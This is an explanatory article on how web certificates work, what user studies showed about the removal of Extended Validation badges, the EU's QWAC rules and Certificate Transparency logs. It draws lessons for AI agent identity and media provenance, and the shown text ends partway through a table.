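# Lessons from web certificates for the identity of AI agents and the provenance of media

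## How web certificates work and what they prove

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named domain, such as a bank's web address. Organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) check applicants and sign the certificates, and browsers examine one each time they open a secure page. The system dates from the 1990s, so there is a long record of what works when strangers need to know who they are dealing with online. Browser makers tried showing people a badge with the verified name of the company behind a site, but later removed it from the address bar. They had more success with public logs of certificates, which software checks and the major browsers now require. This record is also useful to people building identity systems for AI agents or labels for generated media, because they reuse much of the same machinery.

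### One visit to a bank's website

Suppose a customer types her bank's domain name into a browser. The browser uses the domain name system (DNS) to translate the name into the numerical address of a server, then connects to that server. Nothing so far shows that the server belongs to the bank, since whoever runs the wifi she is using could have diverted the connection. So the server has to present a certificate before it and the browser exchange anything private.

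The certificate relies on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The bank's server keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. It can use the private key to compute a signature for any piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the data and the key. If a single character of the data changes, the check fails.

Anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to the bank, so a CA vouches for whose key it is. The CA creates a certificate that lists the domain name, the public key, a start date and an end date, then signs it with its own private key. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, shows a real example in its post *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). DigiCert, a large CA, signed that certificate, which covers a handful of Cloudflare's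 domain names and numerical addresses and was valid from 2 January 2025 to 21 January 2026.

When the bank's certificate arrives, the browser makes these checks:

1. The name in the certificate has to match the address in the address bar.
2. Today's date has to fall between the start and end dates.
3. The signatures have to lead back to a CA that the browser already trusts. The CA that signed the bank's certificate usually has a certificate too, with the signature of a root CA above it. The browser uses the root's public key to check the lower CA's certificate, takes the public key out of that, and uses it to check the bank's.
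4. The server has to prove that it holds the private key, because anyone can copy a certificate. It signs part of the opening exchange, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate.

If every check passes, the browser and the server agree on encryption keys and the page loads. If any check fails, the customer sees a warning. Browsers also try to check whether the CA has withdrawn the certificate early (revocation), but with much less success.

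The browser here is the verifier, meaning the person or software that checks a credential before relying on it. Its list of trusted roots is called the root store. Browser and operating system makers decide which CAs belong on the list through a process called a root programme. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run one. The whole procedure depends on this list, though hardly any customers look at it.

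### Three levels of checking

How much a certificate proves depends on what the CA did before signing it. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of CAs and browser makers, publishes the rules for public web certificates. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets out what a CA must do at each level of validation.

Domain validation (DV) involves the least checking. In one common method, the CA gives the applicant a long random value, the applicant publishes it in the domain's DNS records, and the CA checks that it is there. Only someone who controls the domain could have put it there. The CA must repeat the lookup from several points on the network, which makes it harder for an attacker to fool it by diverting traffic in one place. The process can be fully automated, and as DigiCert's *Validation levels in CertCentral* explains to customers, the CA does not verify any organisation's identity.

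Organisation validation (OV) adds the name and address of a legal entity. The CA can confirm these with a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone like a lawyer or accountant. It may delegate this work to a registration authority, which checks the applicant's claim and asks the CA to issue the certificate. Since 2017 the rules have forbidden CAs to delegate the domain check in this way.

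Extended validation (EV) involves the most thorough checks. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) require the certificate authority (CA) to establish that the organisation legally exists, has a physical place of business and is operating, and that the people who requested the certificate had the authority to do so. If no suitable database lists the company at its stated address, someone may have to visit and photograph the exterior and the reception area or workspace.

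The times in the table come from *What Are the Validation Methods?*, a help page by the certificate reseller OpenSRS. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google researchers, gives a longer range of days to weeks for EV.

| Level | What the CA checks | Usual time to issue | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV | Control of the domain | Minutes | Who the holder is |
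| OV | Control of the domain; identity and address of the organisation | One to several business days | Whether the organisation is honest, or is the one the visitor has in mind |
| EV | All of the above; physical and operational existence; the requester's authority | Up to a week, sometimes longer | Whether the organisation is honest, law-abiding or safe to deal with |

A certificate at any of these levels doesn't show that its holder is honest. The EV guidelines disclaim any assurance that the holder obeys the law, deals fairly, is safe to do business with or is even actively trading, although the CA has checked that it is able to trade. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV FAQ* says that an EV certificate doesn't show that a site is trustworthy. In its example, a visitor can be sure that a company called Bob's Websites controls a site without knowing whether Bob intends to trick her. The verified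 name may not mean much to her either. Thompson and colleagues mention the personal finance site mint.com, whose certificate gave the legal name Intuit Inc.

A DV certificate proves even less about who runs a site. A fraudster who registers a lookalike of the bank's address controls that address, so he can get a DV certificate within minutes, and his victims get an encrypted connection to him. The banner above Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post on the website of the US standards agency NIST, correctly separates identity from connection security. It tells readers that a .gov address belongs to an official government organisation, and that a lock means they have connected safely to that address. The lock covers only the connection, so readers rely on the restriction on who may have a .gov name to identify the site's owner.

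### Any trusted CA can certify any name

The bank may choose its CA carefully, but that choice does not restrict other CAs. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) explains that CAs face no built-in limit on the names they certify. Any CA in the browser's root store can issue a certificate for the bank's domain, and it will pass the signature check just as the bank's own certificate does. An impersonator can therefore look for the least careful CA in the root store, so every site's protection depends on that CA's standards.

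In the most famous case, intruders used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue hundreds of certificates in 2011. Carelessness can also lead a CA to issue certificates it shouldn't. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service at that address for millions of devices. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the wrong addresses. Issuing a certificate that breaks the rules is called mis-issuance.

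Users were exposed if their software trusted Fina, even though Cloudflare's own certificate came from DigiCert. Microsoft's root store included Fina, while those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack, which would also have required intercepting traffic to 1.1.1.1. A root store that lists both Fina and Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, gives them the same power to issue certificates for any name on the web, though Fina issues far fewer. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from one of Fina's issuing authorities, under 0.00002% of all issuance. Let's Encrypt accounted for 52% of the certificates that Tehrani and colleagues collected.

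Domain owners can limit which CAs may issue certificates for their domains by publishing a CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record in DNS that lists the CAs they permit. Since September 2017, the Forum's rules have required every CA to check for this record before issuing a certificate. Tehrani and colleagues found CAA records at only 5.2% of the 4 million popular domains they scanned. Some entries may also have permitted more CAs than the owners realized. For example, "sectigo.com" matched 21 different CAs. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) describes the mechanism as flawed. Even if more owners used CAA, it would restrain only CAs that follow the rules. The CA itself checks the record, so an intruder who controls the CA's systems can ignore it.

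### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary organisation whose members change its rules, the Baseline Requirements, by ballot. The first edition took effect in July 2012, and version 2.2.8 followed in June 2026. The members have been steadily reducing the maximum lifetime of certificates. It has been 200 days since March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

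The CA/Browser Forum cannot punish anyone, however. It states in the opening paragraph of its rule book that the requirements bind CAs only once software makers adopt and enforce them, so the power to enforce them lies with the root programmes. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires CAs to follow the Forum's rules to be in Chrome's root store, and Google can remove a CA or limit what Chrome accepts from it at its discretion. Few public websites will buy certificates from a CA that loses its place, because their visitors would start seeing warnings.

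Root programmes also set their own requirements. From September 2027, Chrome will generally keep no more than two root certificates per CA owner. According to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), CAs will need more detailed audit reports for audit periods starting in or after July 2027. These reports must describe the auditor's testing procedures and results, which traditional ones seldom do. A "trusted CA" is one that a particular company has decided to trust, and companies can decide differently. Of the big four, only Microsoft trusted Fina.

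### Agents, media and watermarks

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company. Many of those tasks, such as placing an order, involve another company's systems. Fisher argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. One attempt to provide it is the draft specification behind Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, which combines domain names, certificates and a transparency log (a public, append-only record). The Linux Foundation (2026) has said it intends to launch the specification as an open standard. After an internet standards meeting where agent identity kept coming up, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify an agent, and what follows for the people it acts for.

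Signed provenance attaches a record of origin and editing history to a photograph, video or sound file. In Content Credentials, which are built on an industry standard called C2PA, a camera, editing program or AI generator signs the record, and the viewer's software checks the signer against a trust list of accepted issuers. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that it has not changed since, but it does not show that the content is true.

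A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the company behind an AI generator puts into the text, image or sound itself. A detector looks for the pattern later, and no certificate is involved. The pattern can survive copying that removes any attached record, but reading it requires the right detector.

Four questions that the web has had to answer apply to all of these systems:

1. What does a validation level tell the verifier? Extra checking costs time and money, and it is wasted unless the person or software at the other end does something different on learning the result.
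2. How does anyone withdraw trust? Private keys leak, and some holders turn out to be crooks after the CA has signed. A credential that nobody can effectively cancel stays dangerous until it expires.
3. Who reads the record? Fina's certificates sat in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a service that watches those logs for its customers. It still learned of the problem from outsiders, about eighteen months after the first certificate.
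4. Who pays the issuer? On the web the applicant pays, if anyone does, and the visitor who relies on the certificate pays nothing. A CA that turns applicants away loses income, so the pressure to be careful has to come from somewhere other than its customers.

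## Extended Validation: a badge that did not change what users did

The checks behind an EV certificate can take days, and they help an ordinary visitor only if her browser displays the result. When EV arrived in 2007, browser makers added an indicator, meaning a sign that shows a person the result of a check. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green. Firefox, Safari and Chrome later showed the company's legal name in the address bar, typically with its country.

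According to Thompson and colleagues, the EV guidelines gave two purposes for the certificates. The main one was to let a browser tell visitors which legal business they were dealing with, and the other was to help fight phishing, in which a fraudster copies a site to collect passwords or card numbers. A fraudster might copy a bank's pages perfectly, but he should not be able to get an EV certificate in the bank's name. His copy would therefore lack the badge, and visitors would notice and leave.

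CAs also wanted to replace OV, which had a poor reputation. Soroko and Callan (2019) say in *Root Causes 32*, a podcast from the CA Sectigo, that nobody policed OV checks at the time and that practices differed between CAs. EV gave all CAs one published procedure, and they charged a premium for it.

### An early test with 27 people

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested Internet Explorer 7's green bar in September 2006, when it was still new. The 27 participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites. One group saw the green bar there and had read the part of the browser's help file that explained it. Another group saw it without any explanation, and a control group never saw it. All the participants then opened 12 links and judged whether each page was real or fake.

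Some of the fakes had lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others used picture-in-picture, where the page draws a fake browser window, complete with a convincing address bar, inside the real one.

The green bar did not help people spot either kind of fake. When the researchers asked participants afterwards what they had relied on, four people in the trained group mentioned the colour of the address bar, and nobody in the group given no explanation did. But picture-in-picture attacks fooled the trained group more often than the control group. The help file had described the browser's phishing warnings as well as the green bar, and several people assumed that any fake page would set off a warning.

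The warnings themselves seemed to work better. Lookalike addresses fooled people 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, and 11% of the time when it showed a yellow "suspicious page" warning. (This isn't a clean comparison, because the pages with warnings imitated PayPal and the ones without imitated Bank of the West, which none of the participants had heard of.)

Participants knew they were looking for fakes, so real users would probably pay even less attention to the bar. The result is also somewhat more credible because two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which had just built the green bar and had no obvious reason to want it to fail. But the study had only 27 participants, and by 2019 defenders of EV could fairly object that it was old and had tested an old browser.

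### Hiding the badge from Chrome users

Google ran a much larger test. From 15 to 28 January 2019, Thompson and colleagues hid the EV badge from a random 1% of people using the stable version of Chrome, the one most people install. These people saw an ordinary padlock on sites with EV certificates. Another 1% kept the badge as a control group. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser.

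To the user, this looks the same as a perfect copy of a familiar site except for the missing badge. If people relied on the badge, some of them should have hesitated, for example by closing the page or declining to send a form or enter a card number.

| What users did on sites with EV certificates | Badge shown | Badge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% |
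| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Reloaded the page | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the page information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, but the sample was large enough to make the other rows informative too. For form submissions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 percentage points lower without the badge to 0.37 points higher, so the experiment would very likely have detected a drop of half a point. The interval for card numbers is wider and does not rule out a fall of about one point.

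Clicking the badge or padlock opens the page information box, which shows details of the certificate and the site's permissions. People opened the box about twelve times as often when the badge was there, but they hardly ever did anything in it. Thompson and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were curious about the badge or had clicked it by accident because it was large.

The researchers also examined each of the 20 most-visited EV sites, using three measures per site. Of these 60 comparisons, about three should look significant at the usual threshold by chance. Six did, but only one remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. On that site, which the researchers did not name, users without the badge loaded an average of 14.31 pages, against 18.57 for the control group. The effect is small, and they had not adjusted it for how much each person browsed overall. Apart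 from the drop in clicks on the page information box, it is the only sign in the experiment that hiding the badge changed what people did.

### Wrong countries and wrong addresses

Thompson and colleagues could not show real Chrome users false information, so they used surveys to find out whether people read the badge. They showed 592 people in the US a screenshot of PayPal's login page and 650 people in the UK a screenshot of HSBC's. The badge had the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil.

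People said they felt about equally comfortable logging in whichever country code they saw. No more than 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned that the code looked odd. One participant who noticed it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." When the researchers asked what had reassured them, people talked about knowing the site, seeing the padlock or liking the design, and only 1% or 2% mentioned the EV badge.

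The web address helped users little more than the EV badge did. In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google sign-in page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% gave the right answer. The researchers tried six other ways of displaying the address to make the real domain stand out, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt. Most people decide whether to trust a page by how it looks, which a fraudster controls.

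The research has some gaps. The field experiment tested only a missing badge on an otherwise normal page. Thompson and colleagues accept that users might behave differently on a fake PayPal page with an obviously wrong address, where the missing badge could prompt them to look more closely. Chrome also could not detect every way users might have reacted, such as typing a throwaway password. And Google ran the study on its own browser, then announced the badge's removal a few days before the researchers presented their paper. Only another browser maker could independently replicate the study at that scale, because nobody else can hide a badge from millions of people.

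### Accurate names that misled

Even a visitor who read the badge could be misled by the name on it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it. The well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware, so there was no legal conflict. Browsers showed the same name for both companies. Troy Hunt, who writes about web security, puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and says that the certificate took less than an hour.

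The CA, Comodo (now Sectigo), had followed the rules. It revoked the certificate anyway, then apologised and blamed an employee outside senior management. DigiCert had refused to issue Carroll a certificate, citing "risk factors". Two CAs working from the same guidelines had treated the same legitimate company differently, and a visitor could not have known which was more cautious.

Carroll's certificate did record the state where he had registered the company, but browsers left it out of the address bar. Jakob Bohm, a software executive who argued for keeping the badge, thought browsers should have shown more of this context. That probably wouldn't have helped many people, because hardly anyone knows where Stripe is incorporated. The country code survey suggests that most people wouldn't notice even if the badge showed a country on the wrong continent.

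Another researcher got an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified". A browser would display that name where users expect the browser's own security assessment, so a fraudster could have bought something very close to an official endorsement.

Honest companies' badges caused confusion too. Besides mint.com, whose badge read "Intuit Inc.", Hunt points to The SSL Store, a reseller that promoted EV certificates. Its own badge read "Rapid Web Services". Apple gave such mismatches as a reason for dropping company names from Safari, since people choose a destination by its domain and may never have heard of the legal entity behind it. A customer who relied on the badge would have had to look up the right legal name beforehand, or she might have rejected the real SSL Store and accepted the Stripe from Kentucky.

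### The CAs' reply

CAs argued that sites with EV certificates were very rarely phishing sites. This was a serious argument, and it did not depend on visitors noticing the badge.

Their best figures came from an RWTH Aachen University study, *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), which compared almost 10,000 valid certificates from phishing sites with almost 40,000 from benign ones. Sectigo's *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator Should Be Reconsidered* reports that EV certificates made up 0.4% of the phishing group and 7% of the benign group. Sectigo also cites a separate count of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites from February 2019, none of which had an EV certificate.

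CAs also cited a Georgia Tech study, *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), which looked for links between EV certificates and abused domains. According to Soroko and Callan, the study covered 2.6 million domains that had held EV certificates since 2010 and found that 99.99% had no connection with malware distribution or criminal marketplaces. But most domains without EV certificates do not distribute malware either, so measuring how much difference EV makes would require the same figure for ordinary domains.

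Another argument for EV is that it makes fraudsters easier to trace. *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing*, a message to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, argues that an EV applicant leaves "fingerprints" even if he hides behind an agent's address, while a DV applicant can stay anonymous and pay nothing. Soroko and Callan similarly argue that if Carroll had used the Kentucky Stripe for fraud, the police would have known where to start. They add that phishing is profitable because it is cheap and automated, and that a $100 registration fee for every fake domain would make it unprofitable. This seems right for phishing that relies on many domains, although a single well-chosen company could repay its $177 cost very quickly.

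### What a missing badge is worth

By the Aachen figures, an EV badge is good evidence that a site is genuine, but a missing badge is very weak evidence that a site is fake. The standard way to show this is to take the initial odds that a site is genuine and multiply them by the strength of each new piece of evidence, which is how common that evidence is on genuine sites divided by how common it is on fake ones.

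- **Badge present:** 7% of benign sites have one and 0.4% of phishing sites do. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the site is benign by 7 ÷ 0.4, or 17.5.
- **Badge absent:** 99.6% of phishing sites lack one and so do 93% of benign sites. Not seeing it multiplies the odds of phishing by 99.6 ÷ 93, or about 1.07.

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 login pages a woman visits is fake. If a page has an EV badge, the chance that it is fake falls to about 1 in 17,500. If it has no badge, the chance rises only to about 1 in 930, which is too small a change to justify behaving differently. Yet EV was meant to protect her when the badge was missing, because the phishing page is the one without a badge.

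Older figures lead to much the same conclusion. Entrust Datacard and Comodo (2018) examined 6,020 encrypted phishing sites and found that about three, or 0.05%, used EV certificates, compared with 0.70% of all certificates. On those numbers, a badge multiplies the odds that a site is genuine by 14, and its absence raises the odds of phishing by less than 1%. The tenfold gap between 7% and 0.70% probably reflects which benign sites each group of researchers counted, and it makes little difference to the conclusion.

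These are averages over all sites, and she could learn far more from a badge about one particular site. If she remembers that her bank always shows the badge, she can tell that something is almost certainly wrong with a page that lacks it. This is the strongest case for EV, but she has to remember which of her sites have badges and check every time. The Chrome experiment removed the badge from sites that normally had it, and people carried on as before.

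Sectigo responded by comparing the badge to a seat belt. People notice when they aren't wearing one because they are used to feeling it every time they get into a car. Sectigo argued that users had never had the chance to get used to the EV badge in the same way, because each browser maker displayed it differently and kept changing it. It wanted browser makers to agree on a common design and work with CAs to teach people what the badge meant.

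A common design would still not have made a missing badge strong evidence of phishing, because that requires nearly every genuine site to have a badge. If 95% of genuine sites had one, and the share of phishing sites with one stayed at 0.4%, a missing badge would multiply the odds of phishing by about 20. But EV could not have reached 95% under its original rules because, as Jackson and colleagues note, individuals, sole proprietors and unincorporated associations could not get an EV certificate.

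The 0.4% also probably wouldn't have stayed so low if customers had started to insist on the badge. Fraudsters had little reason to buy EV certificates while free DV ones worked. If they had needed the badge, more of them would have paid for it, and some would have broken into sites that already had one. The correlation that CAs pointed to existed partly because people ignored the badge. According to the security company Duo, Chrome engineer Ryan Sleevi called the dataset behind CA-supported research "flawed and arbitrary".

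Sectigo also argued that if EV is a useful signal and popular software ignores it, the fault lies with the software. The user studies don't address this argument. A browser can check every certificate without lapses in attention, so it could weigh the certificate along with all its other data about a page. Drury and Meyer's results give this idea mixed support. They found it generally impossible to tell phishing sites from benign ones by the contents of the certificate alone. But fakes of popular sites usually didn't try to copy the issuer and company details in the real certificate, so a browser with a record of PayPal's usual certificate details could spot many of them. It would also raise false alarms whenever PayPal changed its certificate issuer.

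Other clues in certificates are weak or won't last. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing and benign websites, Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates in 68.0% of the phishing scans and 38.3% of the benign ones, excluding sites on free hosting. Treating Let's Encrypt certificates as suspicious would therefore flag many honest sites. How long a certificate is valid seems more useful for now, since 92.8% of the phishing certificates were valid for 91 days or less, while 38.2% of the benign ones were valid for more than 180 days, but the coming cuts to the maximum lifetime will soon remove that difference.

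### Browsers remove the badge

Apple moved first, in 2018, when Safari stopped showing the company name and just coloured the domain green on sites with EV certificates. On 8 August 2019 O'Brien (2019), in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, announced that Chrome 77, due on 10 September, would move the EV information into the page information box, which users open by clicking the padlock. Four days later Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, relayed similar plans for Firefox 70, due on 22 October.

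In Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, Google relies on the research but also gives reasons that would apply even if the badge had worked a little. The badge took up space, its company names could confuse people, and Chrome was moving towards a neutral display for secure connections. Google acknowledges that no single study proves the badge useless or beyond repair. Mozilla's announcement mentions the doubts about whether people notice a missing badge, and adds that nobody had fixed the problem of duplicate names in the 18 months since the Stripe demonstration.

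The notice started a long argument on Mozilla's mailing list. Paul Wouters objected to the word "relocate", arguing that only a few geeks would find the information in its new place. Bohm wanted Mozilla to reverse the change at once. Peter Bowen, who had worked with certificates for years, asked what problem the badge was meant to solve. Bohm gave the example of a bank customer who follows a fraudulent email to example.net when her bank is at example.com. With EV, he said, she would see at a glance that something was missing. Peter Gutmann replied that EV worked that way in theory, but ten years of experience showed otherwise.

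Gutmann had the stronger argument in this exchange. Thompson and colleagues simulated the situation Bohm's customer faces, with a familiar page and no badge. Soroko and Callan complained, more fairly, that some people do use the badge and gain nothing from its removal. They compared removing it to taking seat belts out of cars because not everyone wears them. But the badge had drawbacks that a seat belt doesn't, as "Identity Verified" showed.

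### Warnings instead of badges

Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers focus on active warnings, which interrupt the user, for instance by filling the whole page before a suspicious site can load. A badge is passive, so it works only if the user looks at it. They suggest showing an active warning when a domain looks very similar to a popular one. As evidence, they cite earlier redesigns of browser warnings about faulty certificates, which got more people to turn back. Redesigns of the EV badge had made it easier to notice or understand but had not helped people detect attacks.

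Warnings also require much less checking by users than a badge does. The software checks every page and shows a warning only when it finds something, so the user can react to what she sees without having to remember what should be there.

Software that warns users about phishing misses some sites. Sectigo cites 2018 tests by NSS Labs in which Google's phishing filter protected users from about 79% of phishing sites at first and 95% after two days, but most phishing sites are gone by then. People may also treat the absence of a warning as approval, like the trained participants in 2006 who trusted fake pages because no warning had appeared. A browser maker that relies on warnings should therefore avoid suggesting that they catch every phishing site.

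Chrome has since replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon for similar reasons, though Safari still has the lock. Lindsay (2026) notes in *Who killed the EV cert?* that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the padlock meant, and that nearly all phishing sites had one by 2023, when Google announced the change.

### The EU brings identity back

By contrast, Article 45 of the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity, requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and show users the verified identity inside them. A comment in Mozilla's source code describes a QWAC as essentially the EU's version of an EV certificate. The main difference is that issuers qualify under EU rules, so browser makers don't have the final say over which issuers' identity claims to accept.

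This caused a bitter dispute, which Dikshit (2025) examines in detail in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*. Security researchers and browser makers published open letters warning of harm to the web's trust system, and supporters of QWACs dismissed their arguments as disinformation. The Internet Society's *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates* raised the objection most relevant to EV's history, that years of experience suggest showing people more security information does not make them safer. It favored secure defaults, with an alert only when something is wrong.

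Duplicate company names also remain a problem. In *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, bozho describes experts asking what would stop someone from opening a company with the same name in another jurisdiction. In the same post, bozho criticises a rule that stops browsers from demanding more of QWAC issuers than the European standards require, because regulations usually set a minimum and allow stricter requirements. But bozho has some sympathy for the EU's position, since Mozilla reserves the right to accept or reject a CA without giving reasons.

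The "2-QWAC" approach has made the scheme easier for websites to adopt by putting the identity in a separate certificate that is cryptographically linked to the site's ordinary one. A shop can keep its free DV certificate for encryption and add a QWAC to show who runs the site. Lindsay, whose company sells QWACs, presents this as the best of both worlds. It does at least separate encryption from identification, which EV had combined, and a site owner can drop the identity certificate without breaking the connection.

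The detailed rules, which iGrant.io reprints under the heading *eIDAS*, apply from 6 January 2027. Before then, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support from Firefox 153 onwards, and according to the release notes the browser now verifies and displays QWACs. In *enable QWACs by default on desktop*, the developer responsible, keeler, marked the change as not affecting Firefox for Android. Chrome's position is less clear, because Chromium's *qwac.cc* shows only that the project had code for handling QWACs by version 139, in 2025, not that users see anything.

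A lot will depend on where browsers put the name. The regulation calls for a "user-friendly" display, according to the passage Scott Helme quotes, and leaves the technical details to browser makers. If they put the name behind a click, very few people will find it. In the Chrome experiment, only 0.45% of users without the badge opened the page information box even once.

Lindsay hopes that AI agents will help revive website identity. Software can at least compare details that people skip. An EV certificate gives the company's registration number and place of registration, so an agent that already has the right number for Stripe could tell the Delaware company from the Kentucky one.

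## Certificate Transparency: public logs that browsers require

On 10 July 2011, intruders who had broken into the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. The major browsers trusted DigiNotar, so the certificate passed their checks. Google's real sites didn't use EV, so a missing EV badge wouldn't have alerted visitors to a fake site.

DigiNotar found the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it didn't tell browser makers or the public. The news came out on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome warned him because the key in the false certificate was not on its built-in list of keys for Google's sites. Few other sites had that protection. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates in its interim report of September 2011.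 It also found about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, that had encountered the false Google certificate. According to Unmitigated Risk, attackers used DigiNotar's false certificates for live surveillance of Iranian users.

Other CAs failed in similar ways. According to Google's *maintaining digital certificate security* (2014), the body that supervises Indian CAs told Google in July 2014 that someone had compromised the issuance process at the National Informatics Centre and that only four certificates had been wrongly issued. Google already knew of others, so the full extent of the breach was unknown. The next year the Chinese CA CNNIC gave an outside company the full authority of a public CA. That authority was apparently used in a proxy, a device that sits between users and the sites they visit. Google (2015) wrote that the case showed again why the web needed Certificate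 Transparency.

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a set of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. Google engineers designed it after the DigiNotar attack, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, published the first specification in 2013. Browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs, so an attacker must log a false certificate for it to work, and the owner of the domain can then find it.

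### From the CA to the monitor

Most certificates now go through these steps:

1. The CA checks the applicant as usual, then makes a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. The CA sends it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate leads back to a root it accepts. It returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, normally 24 hours.
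3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the site's owner, who installs it exactly as before.
4. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps against its own list of accepted logs. Chrome wants two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two different log operators. If there are too few, the visitor gets a full-page warning.
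5. Monitors, which are parties that read the logs, download the new entries and look for ones that shouldn't be there. A bank can run its own monitor or subscribe to a service that emails it whenever a certificate for its domain appears.

The precertificate solves a circular problem. The timestamps must be in the certificate before the CA signs it, but a log can't issue a timestamp for something it hasn't received.

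None of these steps stops a CA from issuing a false certificate. Cloudflare says in its account of the Fina case that the goal is to detect mis-issuance after it happens.

### A tree of eight certificates

A public log is of little use if its operator can quietly delete entries. CT logs prevent this with a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function. The function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in CT. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

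Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator hashes each certificate to get H1 to H8, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together. Repeating this with the new hashes eventually produces a single root hash, which depends on every certificate in the log.

```
                      root
               /               \
          H1234                 H5678
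         /     \               /     \
      H12       H34         H56       H78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The operator signs the root hash and publishes it with the number of entries. Anyone who has that root can then check whether a particular certificate is in the tree without downloading the other seven. For certificate 6, the log supplies three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The checker does the rest:

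1. Hash certificate 6 to get H6.
2. Combine H5 with H6 to get H56.
3. Combine H56 with H78 to get H5678.
4. Combine H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If they match, certificate 6 is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof. To fake one for a missing certificate, the log's operator would need to find hashes that produce the same root, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.

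Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof therefore needs 3 hashes for a log of eight entries, 20 for about a million, and 30 for about a billion. Thirty hashes of 32 bytes come to 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text.

A second proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added certificates to a log. Suppose a monitor saved the root hash when the log had six certificates, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The monitor combines the first two and should get the root it saved. It then combines H56 with H78, combines H1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If the operator had replaced certificate 2 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

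### When a log shows two histories

These proofs don't catch a split view, in which an operator keeps two separate trees and shows them to different people. An operator working with an attacker could show people in the country under attack a tree that contains the false certificate for the bank, and show everyone else, including the bank's monitor, a tree without it. Each tree only ever grows, so each passes every inclusion and consistency check.

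People can catch a log operator that shows them different versions of the log by comparing the signed roots they received, which researchers call gossip. If two signed roots for the same log have the same number of entries but different hashes, this proves that the operator cheated, and the operator can't deny it because it signed both.

Browsers have never adopted gossip on a large scale, partly for privacy reasons. A browser that asked a log for an inclusion proof on every visit would reveal to the log's operator which sites its user visits. So browsers generally accept the timestamp, which is only the operator's promise to log the certificate, without checking that the certificate was logged. Chrome compares a small sample of timestamps with Google's own copy of the logs. The rule about two operators also makes a split view harder, since an attacker would need to corrupt a CA and two log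 operators, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Three years from the EV badge to every new certificate

If Chrome had begun rejecting all unlogged certificates in 2013, almost every site on the web would have stopped loading. Google therefore started with EV certificates, which were relatively rare.

| Date | Browser | What it required |
|---|---|---|
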